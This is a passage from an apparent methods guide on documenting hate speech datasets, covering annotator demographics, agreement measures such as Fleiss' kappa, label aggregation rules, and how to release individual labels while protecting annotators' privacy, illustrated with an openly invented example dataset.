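Age and gender are on the list because they are easy to collect and show obvious gaps in a pool, such as a lack of anyone over 30. They are not a substitute for the rows above them. Hakimi and colleagues give a good example of the annotator description a small team can provide. They report that their six annotators were aged 19 to 60, that four were women and two were men, that all lived in Germany, and that two had first languages other than German (Portuguese and Japanese). They also acknowledge the lack of information on political leanings as a limitation, since these may affect how people interpret comments about immigrants.

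Readers learn more from annotators' attitudes than from their demographics when a project collects opinions and the attitudes relate to the content. If the posts are about Black people, answers to a few questions about racist beliefs will probably explain more of the variation in labels than the annotators' race, age and gender combined. Sap and colleagues recommend reporting such attitudes with the dataset, and in their second experiment they used a single question for each attitude to save time. But the pool of annotators has to be large. With a dozen annotators, nobody can separate the effect of an attitude from the habits of the two or three people who hold it, and the answers could embarrass someone whom colleagues recognise.

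Annotators' attitudes should matter less in prescriptive projects, but they can still affect labels. The American misogyny study also included interviews with nine crowdworkers. One said he would follow a task's definition of hate speech if it gave one, and use his own if it didn't. Most put the instructions first, largely because they wanted to get paid, but another worker sometimes let her own values override the instructions, which she said got her into trouble. For a small prescriptive team, the best check is how often each annotator marks posts as hateful, because this measures strictness directly instead of inferring it from politics or age.

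Teams should ask most of their personal questions after the labelling, as Pei and Jurgens and the misogyny researchers did, because questions about identity can influence the answers that follow. If a team recruits annotators because they belong to a targeted group, it has to ask about membership beforehand. Annotators should be able to decline to answer, but many won't mind answering. More than 95% of Pei and Jurgens' participants filled in the questionnaire.

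Papers also need to say who labelled which posts. *Who and What?* found that Hindu annotators gave lower ratings to comments with many misspellings and slang words. On inspection, this seemed to be due to chance in how comments were assigned, because Hindu annotators had received more of these comments and mostly judged them not hateful. Readers who saw only totals for the annotator pool could have mistaken this for a cultural difference.

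### Should researchers describe themselves?

Some papers include a position statement, in which the researchers describe their own background and how it may have affected their work. In *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) argue for paying attention to researchers' identities. Researchers choose the definition of hate speech and the groups to study, and their experiences may influence both choices. Yu and colleagues reviewed datasets published up to March 2022 and found that researchers at American institutions produced more datasets than those in any other country, and that few datasets covered hatred based on age or body image. This pattern fits their argument, but funding and the availability of data could also explain it.

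Researchers also influence individual labels, most directly when they do the labelling themselves. Waseem compared the new labels with those in an earlier dataset that Waseem and Dirk Hovy had labelled themselves. One other person had reviewed their labels, but only for the posts they had marked as hateful. On the 2,876 tweets in both datasets, kappa was only 0.14 on average, and in most disagreements the earlier label was the hateful one. Waseem suggests that personal bias may have affected the earlier labels.

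There are also good reasons not to require position statements. A researcher may not want to reveal a sexual orientation or religion, especially in a country where doing so is dangerous. Some readers might dismiss a dataset because of its authors' identities without looking at the labels. The ecological fallacy applies to researchers as well, so readers can infer very little about how researchers define hate speech from a statement like "the authors are two White women and a Black man", and can learn much more from the definition itself.

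A reasonable compromise is to base what each author discloses on their role in the project. Authors who labelled posts, set the practice answers or settled disputes should give the same information as the other annotators, including whether they belong to the targeted groups, if they can do so safely. Other authors need only describe their relevant expertise, funding, and any work with the affected communities. A longer personal statement can be useful but should be voluntary.

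### The annotator entry for the invented dataset

The team behind the invented dataset used prescriptive annotation and had only 12 annotators, so it has little use for questions about education, politics or attitudes. It reports country, language, age, gender, relevant work and membership of the targeted group, along with how strictly each annotator labelled:

> All 12 annotators live in the United States and use English every day, and ten speak it as their first language. They are aged 23 to 58. Seven are women and five are men. Three belong to the minority group that most of the posts are about. Two have worked for organisations that oppose hate speech. The team assigned posts at random, so 2,290 posts had no annotator from the minority group, 2,950 had one, 730 had two and 30 had three. Individual annotators marked between 22% and 37% of their posts as hateful. The team asked about group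 membership during recruitment and about everything else after the labelling. Annotators could decline any question, but none did. The team did not ask about education, politics, attitudes or experience of abuse. Two authors and the member of the community organisation set the answers to the practice posts, and of these three people only the member of the organisation belongs to the minority group.

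## Reporting disagreement and how labels were combined

When several people label the same post, some of them will disagree, whatever their backgrounds. A paper should report how often annotators disagreed, which annotators were involved, and how the team combined the labels for each post into one. It should also include enough detail for readers to tell careless labeling from real differences of opinion.

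### Calculating agreement

When three or more people label each post, the usual measure is Fleiss' kappa. It compares the observed agreement, P, with the agreement expected by chance, Pe:

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

For a single post, agreement is the share of pairs of labels that match. If a post has n labels, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers in each category, this share is:

[n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

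P is the average of this share over all posts. Pe is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all the labels.

With three annotators and two categories, a post scores 1 if all three agree. If they split two to one, it scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs matches. Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*, describe a dataset of 15,000 Reddit comments, mostly in Indonesian. Three annotators from a pool of 14 decided whether each comment was an attack. All three agreed on 49.4% of comments and two of the three on the rest, so the observed agreement is:

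P = 0.494 + 0.506 × 1/3 = 0.663

The reported kappa is only 0.314, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.508. The two-thirds agreement "on the rest" was guaranteed, because with two options at least two of three annotators always agree. Annotators who chose at random, using each label as often as these did, would have been unanimous on about 26% of comments.

Other annotation designs need different coefficients. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who label the same posts, and it calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label. Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels, so different people can label different posts, but every post needs the same number of labels. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), it also assumes that annotators are drawn at random for each post, which isn't true of a small team that labels everything.

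Krippendorff's alpha suits datasets in which some posts have more labels than others. It can also handle rating scales, where ratings of 4 and 5 are a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha is closely related to Fleiss' kappa when there are several annotators.

### Why kappa depends on how common hate is

Two datasets can have the same observed agreement and very different kappas:

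| | 10% of labels are "hateful" | 50% of labels are "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |
| If one annotator chooses "hateful", how often another does too | 50% | 90% |

The last row shows that the lower kappa reflects a real difference in agreement. In the first dataset, annotators agree mostly about harmless posts, and when one labels a post "hateful", another does the same only half the time. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives an extreme example, in which one annotator marks a single post out of 100 as hateful and the other marks none. They agree on 99% of the posts, but kappa is 0.

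Kappa depends on how labels are distributed across categories, so kappas from a random sample and from a sample collected by searching for slurs are hard to compare. A paper should report raw agreement and the share of labels in each category along with kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement to separate inconsistent judging from the effects of a lopsided label distribution.

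One agreement figure for a whole dataset can also hide large differences between labels. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four annotators labelled the same 158 song segments. Kappa was 0.65 for toxicity overall, but 0.84 for profanity and 0.50 for references to gangs. If every annotator gives every item the same label, kappa can't be calculated, because chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The paper should report that kappa is undefined instead of reporting 0.

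James also recommends confidence intervals, which matter most when a team measures agreement on a small sample. If the invented dataset had a kappa of 0.58, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.56 to 0.60 for all 6,000 posts, but 0.44 to 0.71 for a sample of 100.

No threshold for annotator agreement is generally valid. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* cites a rule that treats labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable, but calls such limits arbitrary. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) lists alphas of 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64 for three earlier toxicity datasets, all below that limit. It is more informative to compare a dataset's agreement with that of others that used similar posts and categories.

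### Ways of combining labels

The rule for combining labels can matter more than anything the annotators do. Haber and colleagues used majority vote, which made 6,173 comments attacks. Their published figures also allow an estimate of what other rules would have produced, assuming that fewer than half of the individual labels were "attack":

| Rule | Comments labelled as attacks |
|---|---|
| All three annotators must choose "attack" | About 2,900 (20%) |
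| Majority vote | 6,173 (41%) |
| One "attack" label is enough | About 10,500 (70%) |
| Discard split comments | About 2,900 of the remaining 7,400 (39%) |

Majority vote gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous decision. In Haber and colleagues' data, one annotator disagreed on about half of the comments labelled as attacks. A paper should report how many posts in each category had split votes and how ties were resolved. Ties can occur when a post has an even number of labels or when there are more than two categories.

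Under the **any positive** rule, one "hateful" label is enough to mark a post as hateful. This suits projects where missing a hateful post is worse than flagging a harmless one, but it lets a single careless or unusually strict annotator decide. The result also depends on how many people label each post. If each annotator has a 10% chance of marking a post as hateful, the chance that its final label is "hateful" is 27% with three annotators and 41% with five. Papers need to report the threshold and the number of labels per post. Tonneau and colleagues show how to check whether the threshold matters. They repeated an analysis of scam tweets with three definitions, ranging from tweets flagged by one annotator to tweets flagged by all three.

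**Expert adjudication** leaves the final label to someone with more knowledge or authority. Readers need to know who the expert was, whether they saw the earlier labels, which posts they reviewed, and how many labels they changed. If the expert reviews only posts that at least one annotator marked as hateful, the review can remove false positives but can't find hate that every annotator missed.

Some teams instead trust whichever annotator seems more reliable. For part of the data in *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), two annotators labelled each tweet. When they disagreed, the team used the label from the annotator whose earlier labels had matched other people's more often. This can filter out careless work, but an annotator who recognises coded insults that others miss would also count as unreliable. A paper that weighs annotators this way should publish the formula and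 each annotator's score.

Discussion can greatly raise agreement. For *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), three annotators labelled 50 sentences from reviews of scientific papers. The two who agreed most then labelled another 300, and their kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.92 after discussion. Even the 0.60 may be higher than another pair would have reached, because the team chose these two for their agreement. A paper should therefore report both the agreement before discussion and how the team chose the participants.

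**Discarding disputed posts** makes a test easier. The peer review team kept only the 313 sentences out of 350 on which its annotators agreed. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained a classifier on HateXplain, in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The classifier correctly labelled 80% of the posts with unanimous labels and 58% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 69%, so discarding the disputed posts would have raised its score by 11 points without any change to the classifier. Teams that discard posts should report how many there were, which groups they were about, and how the labels were split, and preferably release the discarded posts separately.

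**Keeping the distribution** means recording, for example, that two of three annotators chose "hateful". This preserves disagreement, but three labels are a very small sample of opinion. If 30% of people would call a post hateful, there is a 34% chance that none of three randomly chosen annotators will, and a 22% chance that at least two will. A paper should therefore report the number of labels behind each distribution and which population, if any, the annotators represent.

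A dataset paper should also recommend a way to test classifiers. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes competitions that score models by how close their predicted label distribution is to the annotators'. Training on distributions doesn't necessarily make classifiers more accurate on disputed posts. When Muhumuza and colleagues tried it, accuracy on those posts was still 58%, though accuracy doesn't measure how well a model predicts a split among annotators.

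### Who labels which posts

In the invented dataset, the three annotators from the targeted group can form a majority only if at least two of them label the same post. Drawing three people at random from the pool of 12 gives 220 combinations. Of these, 84 include nobody from the group, 108 include one member, 27 include two, and one includes all three.

To see what this does to the labels, take again a coded insult that 80% of the group's members but only 20% of other annotators mark as hateful:

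| Members among the three annotators | Share of posts | Chance that the majority label is "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 10% |
| One | 49.1% | 30% |
| Two | 12.3% | 70% |
| Three | 0.5% | 90% |

Overall, the dataset would label about 28% of posts with this insult as hateful, although four out of five members consider them hateful.

Assigning one annotator from the group to every post would raise the share of these posts labelled hateful only from 28% to 30%, because the other two annotators could still outvote that person. Assigning two would raise it to 70%, but each of the three members would have to label 4,000 posts instead of 1,500 and read far more abuse aimed at their own group. The team could recruit more members, or send a post to adjudication whenever a member is outvoted.

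Collecting more labels per post helps less when a group of annotators is small. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a statistical model that estimates a separate label for each group while discounting careless answers. In simulations, five labels per post were enough to recover a group's view with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of the annotator pool. When a group made up 10%, even 15 labels were not enough. Ivey and colleagues conclude that teams should make sure each group labels enough posts instead of simply collecting more labels.

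Their model assumes that each group has one correct answer per post. This is doubtful for slurs, because the annotators in Chance and colleagues' study agreed little within their own communities. When Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real offensiveness ratings, the method did not significantly improve the results.

A paper should therefore report who was in the pool and who labelled which posts together. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), a Turkish dataset on prejudice against people who stutter, gives most of this information. One of its four annotators stutters. Each post first went to one annotator, and all four labelled a random subset of 645 posts to measure agreement. Readers can see that the annotator who stutters did not provide the first label for every post, and that the dataset relied on a separate review to bring in that person's experience.

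If a dataset covers several groups, the paper should give these counts separately for posts about each group. A Muslim annotator brings first-hand knowledge to labeling posts about Muslims, but not necessarily to labeling posts about disabled people.

### When low agreement is a finding

Low agreement can be a finding in a descriptive project. In a prescriptive project it is a warning sign, but the annotators aren't always at fault. Haber and colleagues' annotators were trained and had extensive guidelines, yet kappa was 0.314. Only six of the 14 had at least an intermediate command of Malay, the main language of about 11% of the comments. The team had also picked about 2,500 comments because a classifier's predictions for them were uncertain, so many were probably hard for people too. Calculating kappa separately by language and by selection method would show how much each contributed to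 the low agreement.

The simplest check for the cause of disagreement is to compare annotators in pairs. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell from 62% to 39% in a round that included a new annotator. The new annotator agreed with each of the other two barely more than chance would predict, and marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, compared with their 30.0% and 24.7%. This traces the disagreement to the new annotator but does not show who was right, because the new annotator may have misunderstood the guidelines or noticed stigma that the others had stopped seeing.

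Attention checks can help rule out the possibility that annotators disagree because some aren't reading the posts, since someone who fails several checks probably isn't. Passing doesn't prove that a person was careful with difficult posts.

Comparing agreement within and between groups can show whether a disagreement follows group lines. With the coded insult, two members of the targeted group would agree 68% of the time, as would two non-members, but a member and a non-member would agree only 32% of the time. Careless work would usually lower agreement within groups as well. Random allocation makes this check harder because two members seldom label the same post. In the invented dataset, this happened only 760 times.

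A team can also ask annotators for their reasons. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that led to their decision. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts where annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. These made up 43% of the disputed test posts. In 73% of annotation pairs with different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially, which suggests that people noticed the same words but had different thresholds for hate. The overlap is weaker evidence for short posts with one obvious slur, because even a careless reader would highlight it. Muhumuza and colleagues also acknowledge that, with three labels per post, they can't rule out simple mistakes.

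For *ToxiREX*, annotators reviewed their own disagreements and sorted them into errors, differences of interpretation, and different but equally correct answers. Before this review, their answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted equally correct answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences of interpretation. Such a review takes time, and annotators may be reluctant to admit mistakes, but it can show that a low figure comes partly from how the team counts agreement.

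### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Another check is to give annotators some of the same posts again later. If someone's answers change, that disagreement can't be due to a stable difference between people. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) did this with 16 American crowdworkers, who labelled 50 posts from a dataset of offensive language twice, two weeks apart. On average, the crowdworkers gave the same answer both times for 74.4% of the posts. The figure was 74.5% in an earlier hate speech experiment that the paper cites, which used a similar interval.

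Different annotators agreed on 68.3% of the posts, which means they disagreed on about 32%. Annotators also disagreed with their own earlier answers about 26% of the time, so much of the apparent disagreement between people may be inconsistency within each person. But Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose posts that the original annotators had disagreed about, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary posts.

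They proposed using the two kinds of agreement to diagnose a dataset. If annotators agree with themselves but not with each other, they probably have different opinions. If they agree with neither themselves nor each other, the posts may be ambiguous or the labelling may be poor. The idea is sensible, but their test did not support it. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these categories had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The researchers' agreement on the categories was also low (kappa 0.26 for the offensive-language posts), so the test may have failed because the categories were unreliable.

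Having annotators label some posts a second time is an inexpensive way to find out how stable a dataset's labels are. Yet Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported repeat labels in an archive of more than 80,000, and only one of the 56 was about abusive language. A paper should report how many posts annotators labeled twice, how the team chose those posts, and how much time passed between the two labels. If it was only a few minutes, people may remember their first answer.

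### The disagreement entry for the invented dataset

For the invented dataset, the entry could read as follows:

> The team assigned three randomly chosen annotators to each post and used the majority label, without adjudicating, discussing or discarding any posts. All three annotators agreed on 4,440 posts (980 hateful and 3,460 not hateful). The other 1,560 split two to one, with a hateful majority on 720 and a non-hateful majority on 840, so 1,700 posts have the aggregated label "hateful". Pairwise agreement was 0.83, 29% of individual labels were "hateful", and Fleiss' kappa was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.60). These figures use the new labels for the 140 posts that annotators relabelled under version 1.1 of the guidelines. On 340 of the 2,950 posts with one annotator from the minority group, the other two outvoted that annotator, who had chosen "hateful" in 215 of these cases.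 Pairs from the group agreed 85% of the time, pairs from outside it 84%, and mixed pairs 81%. Between 27 and 30 April 2026, each annotator relabelled 50 randomly chosen posts they had already labelled, without seeing their first answers. They gave the same answer in 534 of 600 cases (89%). This took about seven more paid hours in total.

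## Releasing individual labels without exposing annotators

The disagreement entry for the invented dataset gives the totals that its team chose to calculate. Users with other questions need the individual labels, preferably with a number linking each annotator's labels and with that annotator's relevant characteristics. But the more a team releases about each annotator, the easier that person is to identify.

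### Whose views majority labels leave out

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels represent the annotators who supplied them. For three datasets, on hate speech, sentiment and emotion, they calculated kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels for the same texts. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators who labelled whether texts expressed disgust, and similarly low for more than 450 of the 1,481 who labelled sentiment. These annotators probably agreed even less with the other annotators, because each annotator's own label counted towards the majority.

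Some of these annotators may have been careless. Prabhakaran and colleagues used the sentiment dataset, which includes demographics, to check whether low agreement was more common in some groups. Average kappa was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. Agreement did not differ significantly by gender or political affiliation.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26), and it concerns sentiment, not hate speech. The reported test also implies about 2,390 observations from 1,481 annotators, so it may have counted some people more than once. The evidence that majority labels leave out many individuals is therefore stronger than the evidence that they favour particular groups.

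The paper distinguishes four levels of release, each of which lets users do more than the one before:

| What the team releases | What users can do |
|---|---|
| One aggregated label per post | Train and test classifiers on the team's own rule |
| Counts per post, such as two "hateful" labels out of three | Apply a different threshold, find disputed posts |
| Individual labels with annotator numbers | Compare how strict annotators are, leave one out, model each person separately |
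| Individual labels with numbers and characteristics | See which groups lose votes, recalculate labels for one group |

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing individual labels, preferably anonymously, and adding demographics "when viable to do so responsibly". They also ask teams to document how they recruited and selected annotators, and how they assigned posts to them.

In the invented dataset, 1,560 posts have one dissenting label each. The counts per post would be the same whether each of the 12 annotators dissented 130 times or two of them supplied most of the dissent. If each label carries an annotator number, users can tell these cases apart. They can also remove the strictest annotator and recalculate the majority. The paper gives only a total for the 215 posts on which a member of the minority group chose "hateful" and was outvoted. Users who also know which annotators belong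 to that group can find those posts and have someone review them.

### How someone could identify an annotator

An annotator number hides a person's name but still links all of that person's labels. In the invented dataset, anyone who discovers which number belongs to a person can read that person's judgements of 1,500 posts.

An unusual combination of characteristics is the most obvious clue to an annotator's identity. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of software that anonymises text, gives the example of a 30-year-old female chief executive, who is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one. In a small pool of annotators, even ordinary characteristics can be unique. *HateDay* (2024), a multilingual dataset of tweets, had three annotators for French. The paper reports that two were men and one was a woman, all had master's degrees, and two were French citizens and one was Canadian. These details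 are useful to readers, but a colleague could probably recognise the Canadian from them.

Publishing annotators' platform IDs can also expose them. Amazon Mechanical Turk gives each worker a 14-character ID, and Amazon uses the same ID for that person's other activity on its sites. *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (UT Austin News, 2013) reported that a web search for an ID often turned up product reviews and wish lists, and sometimes the worker's name and picture. *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* (Lease, 2013) urged researchers not to post these IDs online and noted that workers had asked researchers not to. Shmueli and colleagues found a paper that printed worker IDs in a figure.

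Teams should replace worker IDs with random numbers, and use new ones for each dataset so that nobody can combine a person's labels from several projects. Hashing the IDs with a standard function is less safe, because anyone who has hired workers on the platform has a list of real IDs and can hash those the same way and look for matches.

Labels and other answers can also expose annotators. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) shows that answers to seemingly harmless, non-demographic survey questions can predict annotators' race and gender much better than chance. Removing the demographic columns from a file may therefore not be enough if the file includes a long questionnaire.

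Identifying annotators could lead to their harassment. Someone whose post an annotator marked as hateful might want revenge, and an annotator who marked very little as hateful could be accused of racism. Shmueli and colleagues discuss psychological harm and loss of privacy but not harassment by outsiders, so it is hard to say how often it happens. The danger is greatest for annotators recruited because they belong to a group that the posts attack.

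*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), a paper on medical images, argues that releasing individual labels carries little risk, because identifying annotators would take considerable effort if their ID numbers are random and the data has only loose links to institutions and times. This is convincing for doctors labelling X-rays, but less so for hate speech, where labels can reveal an annotator's politics and strangers have more reason to look for the person behind them.

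### Sensitive characteristics under the GDPR

The GDPR's special categories of personal data include ethnicity, political opinions and sexual orientation. The European Commission's list also includes health, which could cover an annotator's disability. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9*, a team can record such data with explicit consent or under other exceptions, including one for research with safeguards.

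The article *Processing of special categories of personal data* covers data "revealing" political opinions. This could arguably include a set of labels on political posts, even if the team never asked annotators about their politics. A team that replaces names with numbers but keeps a list matching the two still holds personal data, so the law still applies.

These rules may change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

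### Safeguards, from the questionnaire to the release

Teams should ask annotators only for characteristics they plan to use. Unnecessary questions threaten privacy and may produce false answers. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed about 150 Mechanical Turk workers, and 79.6% said they would answer untruthfully if a question seemed to violate their privacy. Questions about age prompted untruthful answers from 52%, and questions about gender from 41.5%. The survey admitted workers with lower approval ratings than most studies do, so these rates may not apply to other pools. But they are a reason to explain why each question is necessary and to distrust small demographic differences in crowdsourced data.

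Annotators should describe themselves, and every question should have a "prefer not to say" option so that nobody has to lie to protect their privacy. In the same survey, 38.2% of workers reported that the options in gender questions often didn't fit them. Huang and colleagues cite advice to let people describe their gender in their own words and choose more than one ethnicity. In its checklist, ACL Rolling Review also prefers self-reported characteristics to inferred ones. But people's own words can be very distinctive, so a team can collect them as written and publish broader categories.

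Agreeing to label posts doesn't mean agreeing to have those labels published, so before the work begins, annotators need to know whether the team will release their individual labels, which characteristics it will attach to them, who will have access, and the deadline for withdrawing them. In the invented example that Díaz and colleagues use to illustrate CrowdWorkSheets, the team keeps no link between people and their labels, so nobody can withdraw labels afterwards, and the team tells annotators this in advance. A team that wants to allow withdrawal has to keep such a link until the deadline, and protect it. Even then, it can't remove labels from copies that users have already downloaded.

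Annotators can also choose to be identifiable. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a collection of aggressive and biased comments in several Indian languages, names its annotators and states which language each worked on. This gives them credit for difficult work, but naming them is acceptable only if they understand that hostile strangers may read the paper.

The next step is to describe annotators in broad demographic bands. *SGHateCheck* (2024), a set of test sentences in languages of Singapore, describes its 18 annotators as students in their twenties, eight of them women, who are fluent in English and the language they labelled. This tells readers that the annotators are all young, which is the pool's main limitation, without singling anyone out.

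Separate totals for each characteristic are much safer than a table that combines characteristics, but they can still contain categories with one person. Barbarestani and colleagues describe their crowdworkers in separate tables of percentages. Several languages, including Gaelic, have a share of 0.25%, or one person in a pool of about 400. The list also includes an entry for a worker who had revoked consent to share this information. The risk to the one Gaelic speaker is small while the crowdworkers are anonymous, but it would be much greater if the released labels included each worker's languages.

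The team can prevent this by setting a minimum cell size, such as five, and merging categories until each has at least that many people. If the data file links characteristics to labels, the minimum has to apply to every combination of characteristics. Merging is better than leaving a small category blank, because readers can often find the missing number by subtraction. The check takes little effort. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) applied privacy software to the participant information in eight brain-imaging datasets and found two potentially identifiable people among 3,662. Hate speech teams should expect a higher share, because many of their annotator pools have fewer than 20 people.

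Data that remains risky after these steps can go into a file with restricted access. In an example by Díaz and colleagues, a fictional team asks users for their affiliation, contact details and purpose, and looks especially closely at projects that use demographics. Restricted access makes the data harder to reuse, and someone has to answer requests for years, so it makes sense to restrict only the sensitive characteristics.

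### The 14 annotators of a Southeast Asian dataset

Haber and colleagues give one of the more informative descriptions of a small annotator pool. They hired 14 annotators through the freelancing platform Upwork. Eleven were Indonesian, two were Malaysian, and one declined to answer. Ten were women and four were men. Eight were aged 18 to 29 and six were 30 to 39. Annotators described their ethnicity in their own words. Two wrote Chinese, two Malay, two Gorontalo and two Asian. Five gave descriptions that nobody else used: Minang, Javanese, from Flores, from Sumatra, and mixed. The remaining annotator declined to answer.

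Readers gain a lot from knowing where the annotators came from. The paper presents the dataset as centred on Singapore, but at least 13 of the 14 annotators came from other countries. The group was well suited to labelling the Indonesian comments, which make up 81% of the data, but perhaps less suited to the 218 comments in Singlish, Singapore's mixed form of English.

The five unique descriptions are riskier. Many Upwork freelancers have public profiles, and a client or friend who knows of a freelancer from Flores could guess that this person took part. The paper reduces the harm by giving separate totals. It also says the released labels have anonymised annotator IDs, and it mentions no linked characteristics. Someone who recognised the annotator from Flores would still not know which labels were theirs. If the file listed ethnicity beside each ID, those labels would be easy to find.

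The unique descriptions also add little, because only 534 of the 6,173 comments labelled as attacks target a social group. A safer sentence would be "Annotators described their ethnicity in nine different ways, none of which more than two people used." This still shows that the pool was diverse and no single ethnic group dominated it. If the comments had mainly attacked Chinese Indonesians, the number of Chinese annotators would have been worth reporting, with their consent.

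### Should teams collect this information at all?

Some researchers prefer not to collect personal information, because data they don't have can't be stolen or leaked. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports collecting only worker IDs, which its researchers keep secure and do not release. Huang and colleagues advise researchers to ask demographic questions on Mechanical Turk with great care, if at all. The 2024 toxicity study also found that individual ratings could be predicted well without demographics.

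A model that predicts ratings well doesn't show whether members of a targeted group influenced the labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers often omit annotators' demographics, although these are particularly relevant to subjective tasks. If dataset teams don't ask about group membership, readers can't tell whether the targeted group was consistently outvoted or had no annotators at all. The 2024 study also weakens the privacy argument, because its survey answers revealed race and gender anyway.

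Collecting nothing is most justified for particular characteristics in particular places. A team shouldn't record annotators' sexual orientation in a country that punishes homosexuality, however useful the information would be. Where the danger is smaller, a team can use an anonymous questionnaire with no link to the labels. This provides totals for the annotator pool, but nobody can check how members of a group labeled the data. For the main group targeted by the hate speech, that check is usually too important to lose, and restricting access to the linked data is the better solution.

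### A safer annotator entry for the invented dataset

Suppose the minority group in the invented dataset is an ethnic one, and the team also recorded the ethnicity of the other nine annotators. Combining gender, three age bands and ethnicity gives this table:

| | Targeted minority | Largest ethnic group | Other groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Women 30 to 44 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
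| Women 45 and over | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Men under 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Men 30 to 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Men 45 and over | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |

Ten of the 12 annotators, including all three members of the minority group, are the only person with their combination of gender, age and ethnicity. Merging the two older age bands would still leave nine people with a unique combination. If the team instead reports separate totals for gender, age and ethnicity, the smallest category has three people. Three is a low minimum, but a pool of 12 is too small for a much higher one.

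The team's original annotator entry has similar problems. "Aged 23 to 58" gives the exact ages of the youngest and oldest annotators. Readers can also learn from the entry that two annotators had worked for organisations that oppose hate speech, and infer that two did not speak English as their first language.

The entry's exact counts of posts with two annotators from the minority group (730) and with three (30) could also identify those annotators. Anyone with the individual labels could test all 220 possible sets of three annotators, and probably only one set would match these counts and the 340 outvoted posts in the disagreement entry. Both entries should use rounded percentages. Even then, the way the three members' labels agree might identify them, and the team should warn them of this.

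The original consent covered the release of labels without names, but not a link between the labels and group membership, so the team has to ask again. The revised entry could read as follows:

> All 12 annotators live in the United States and use English every day, and most speak it as their first language. Seven are women and five are men. Five are under 30, four are 30 to 44, and three are 45 or over. Three belong to the minority group that most of the posts are about. Some have worked for organisations that oppose hate speech. One of the three people who set the answers to the practice posts belongs to the minority group. The team assigned posts at random, so about 38% had no annotator from the group, 49% had one, and 13% had two or three. Each annotator marked between 22% and 37% of their posts as hateful. The public file contains every label with a random annotator number, but no annotator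 characteristics or labelling times. Researchers who agree in writing not to identify annotators can request a second file that lists the three numbers belonging to members of the minority group. All 12 annotators read this description before publication and gave written consent to both files. They could withdraw their labels until 30 June 2026, when the team deleted the list linking numbers to names and published the data.

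## What surveys of published datasets have found

Few published hate speech datasets come with a description as full as the invented one. Documentation surveys count which details published papers report. Such counts go back to at least 2011, when an analysis cited by Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined annotation and annotators in 96 studies. Three of the four recent surveys described here cover datasets of hate speech and related abuse. The fourth, by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, covers all kinds of annotation at the main computational linguistics conferences.

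### Surveys of hate speech datasets

Wang and colleagues took their 135 datasets, in 36 languages, from a catalogue that researchers maintain and from searches for newer papers. They use "hate speech" broadly, to include offensive language, harassment and cyberbullying. They found no annotator demographics for 78 datasets (58%). The other 57 usually came with only a few characteristics:

| Characteristic | Datasets reporting it, out of 135 |
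|---|---|
| Age | 33 |
| Gender | 33 |
| Language | 32 |
| Education | 18 |
| Nationality or location | 18 |
| Occupation, income or similar | 10 |
| Experience of the subject, social media or online abuse | 7 |
| Sexual orientation | 6 |
| Political leaning | 3 |

Age and gender are reported most often, although they are weak guides to how someone will label a post. The low counts for other attributes are harder to judge. Six datasets report annotators' sexual orientation, which would be reasonable if only a few of the 135 in the sample were about homophobia. The sample also includes several very large datasets whose labels are a platform's own moderation decisions, and the researchers who collected those may have known nothing about the moderators.

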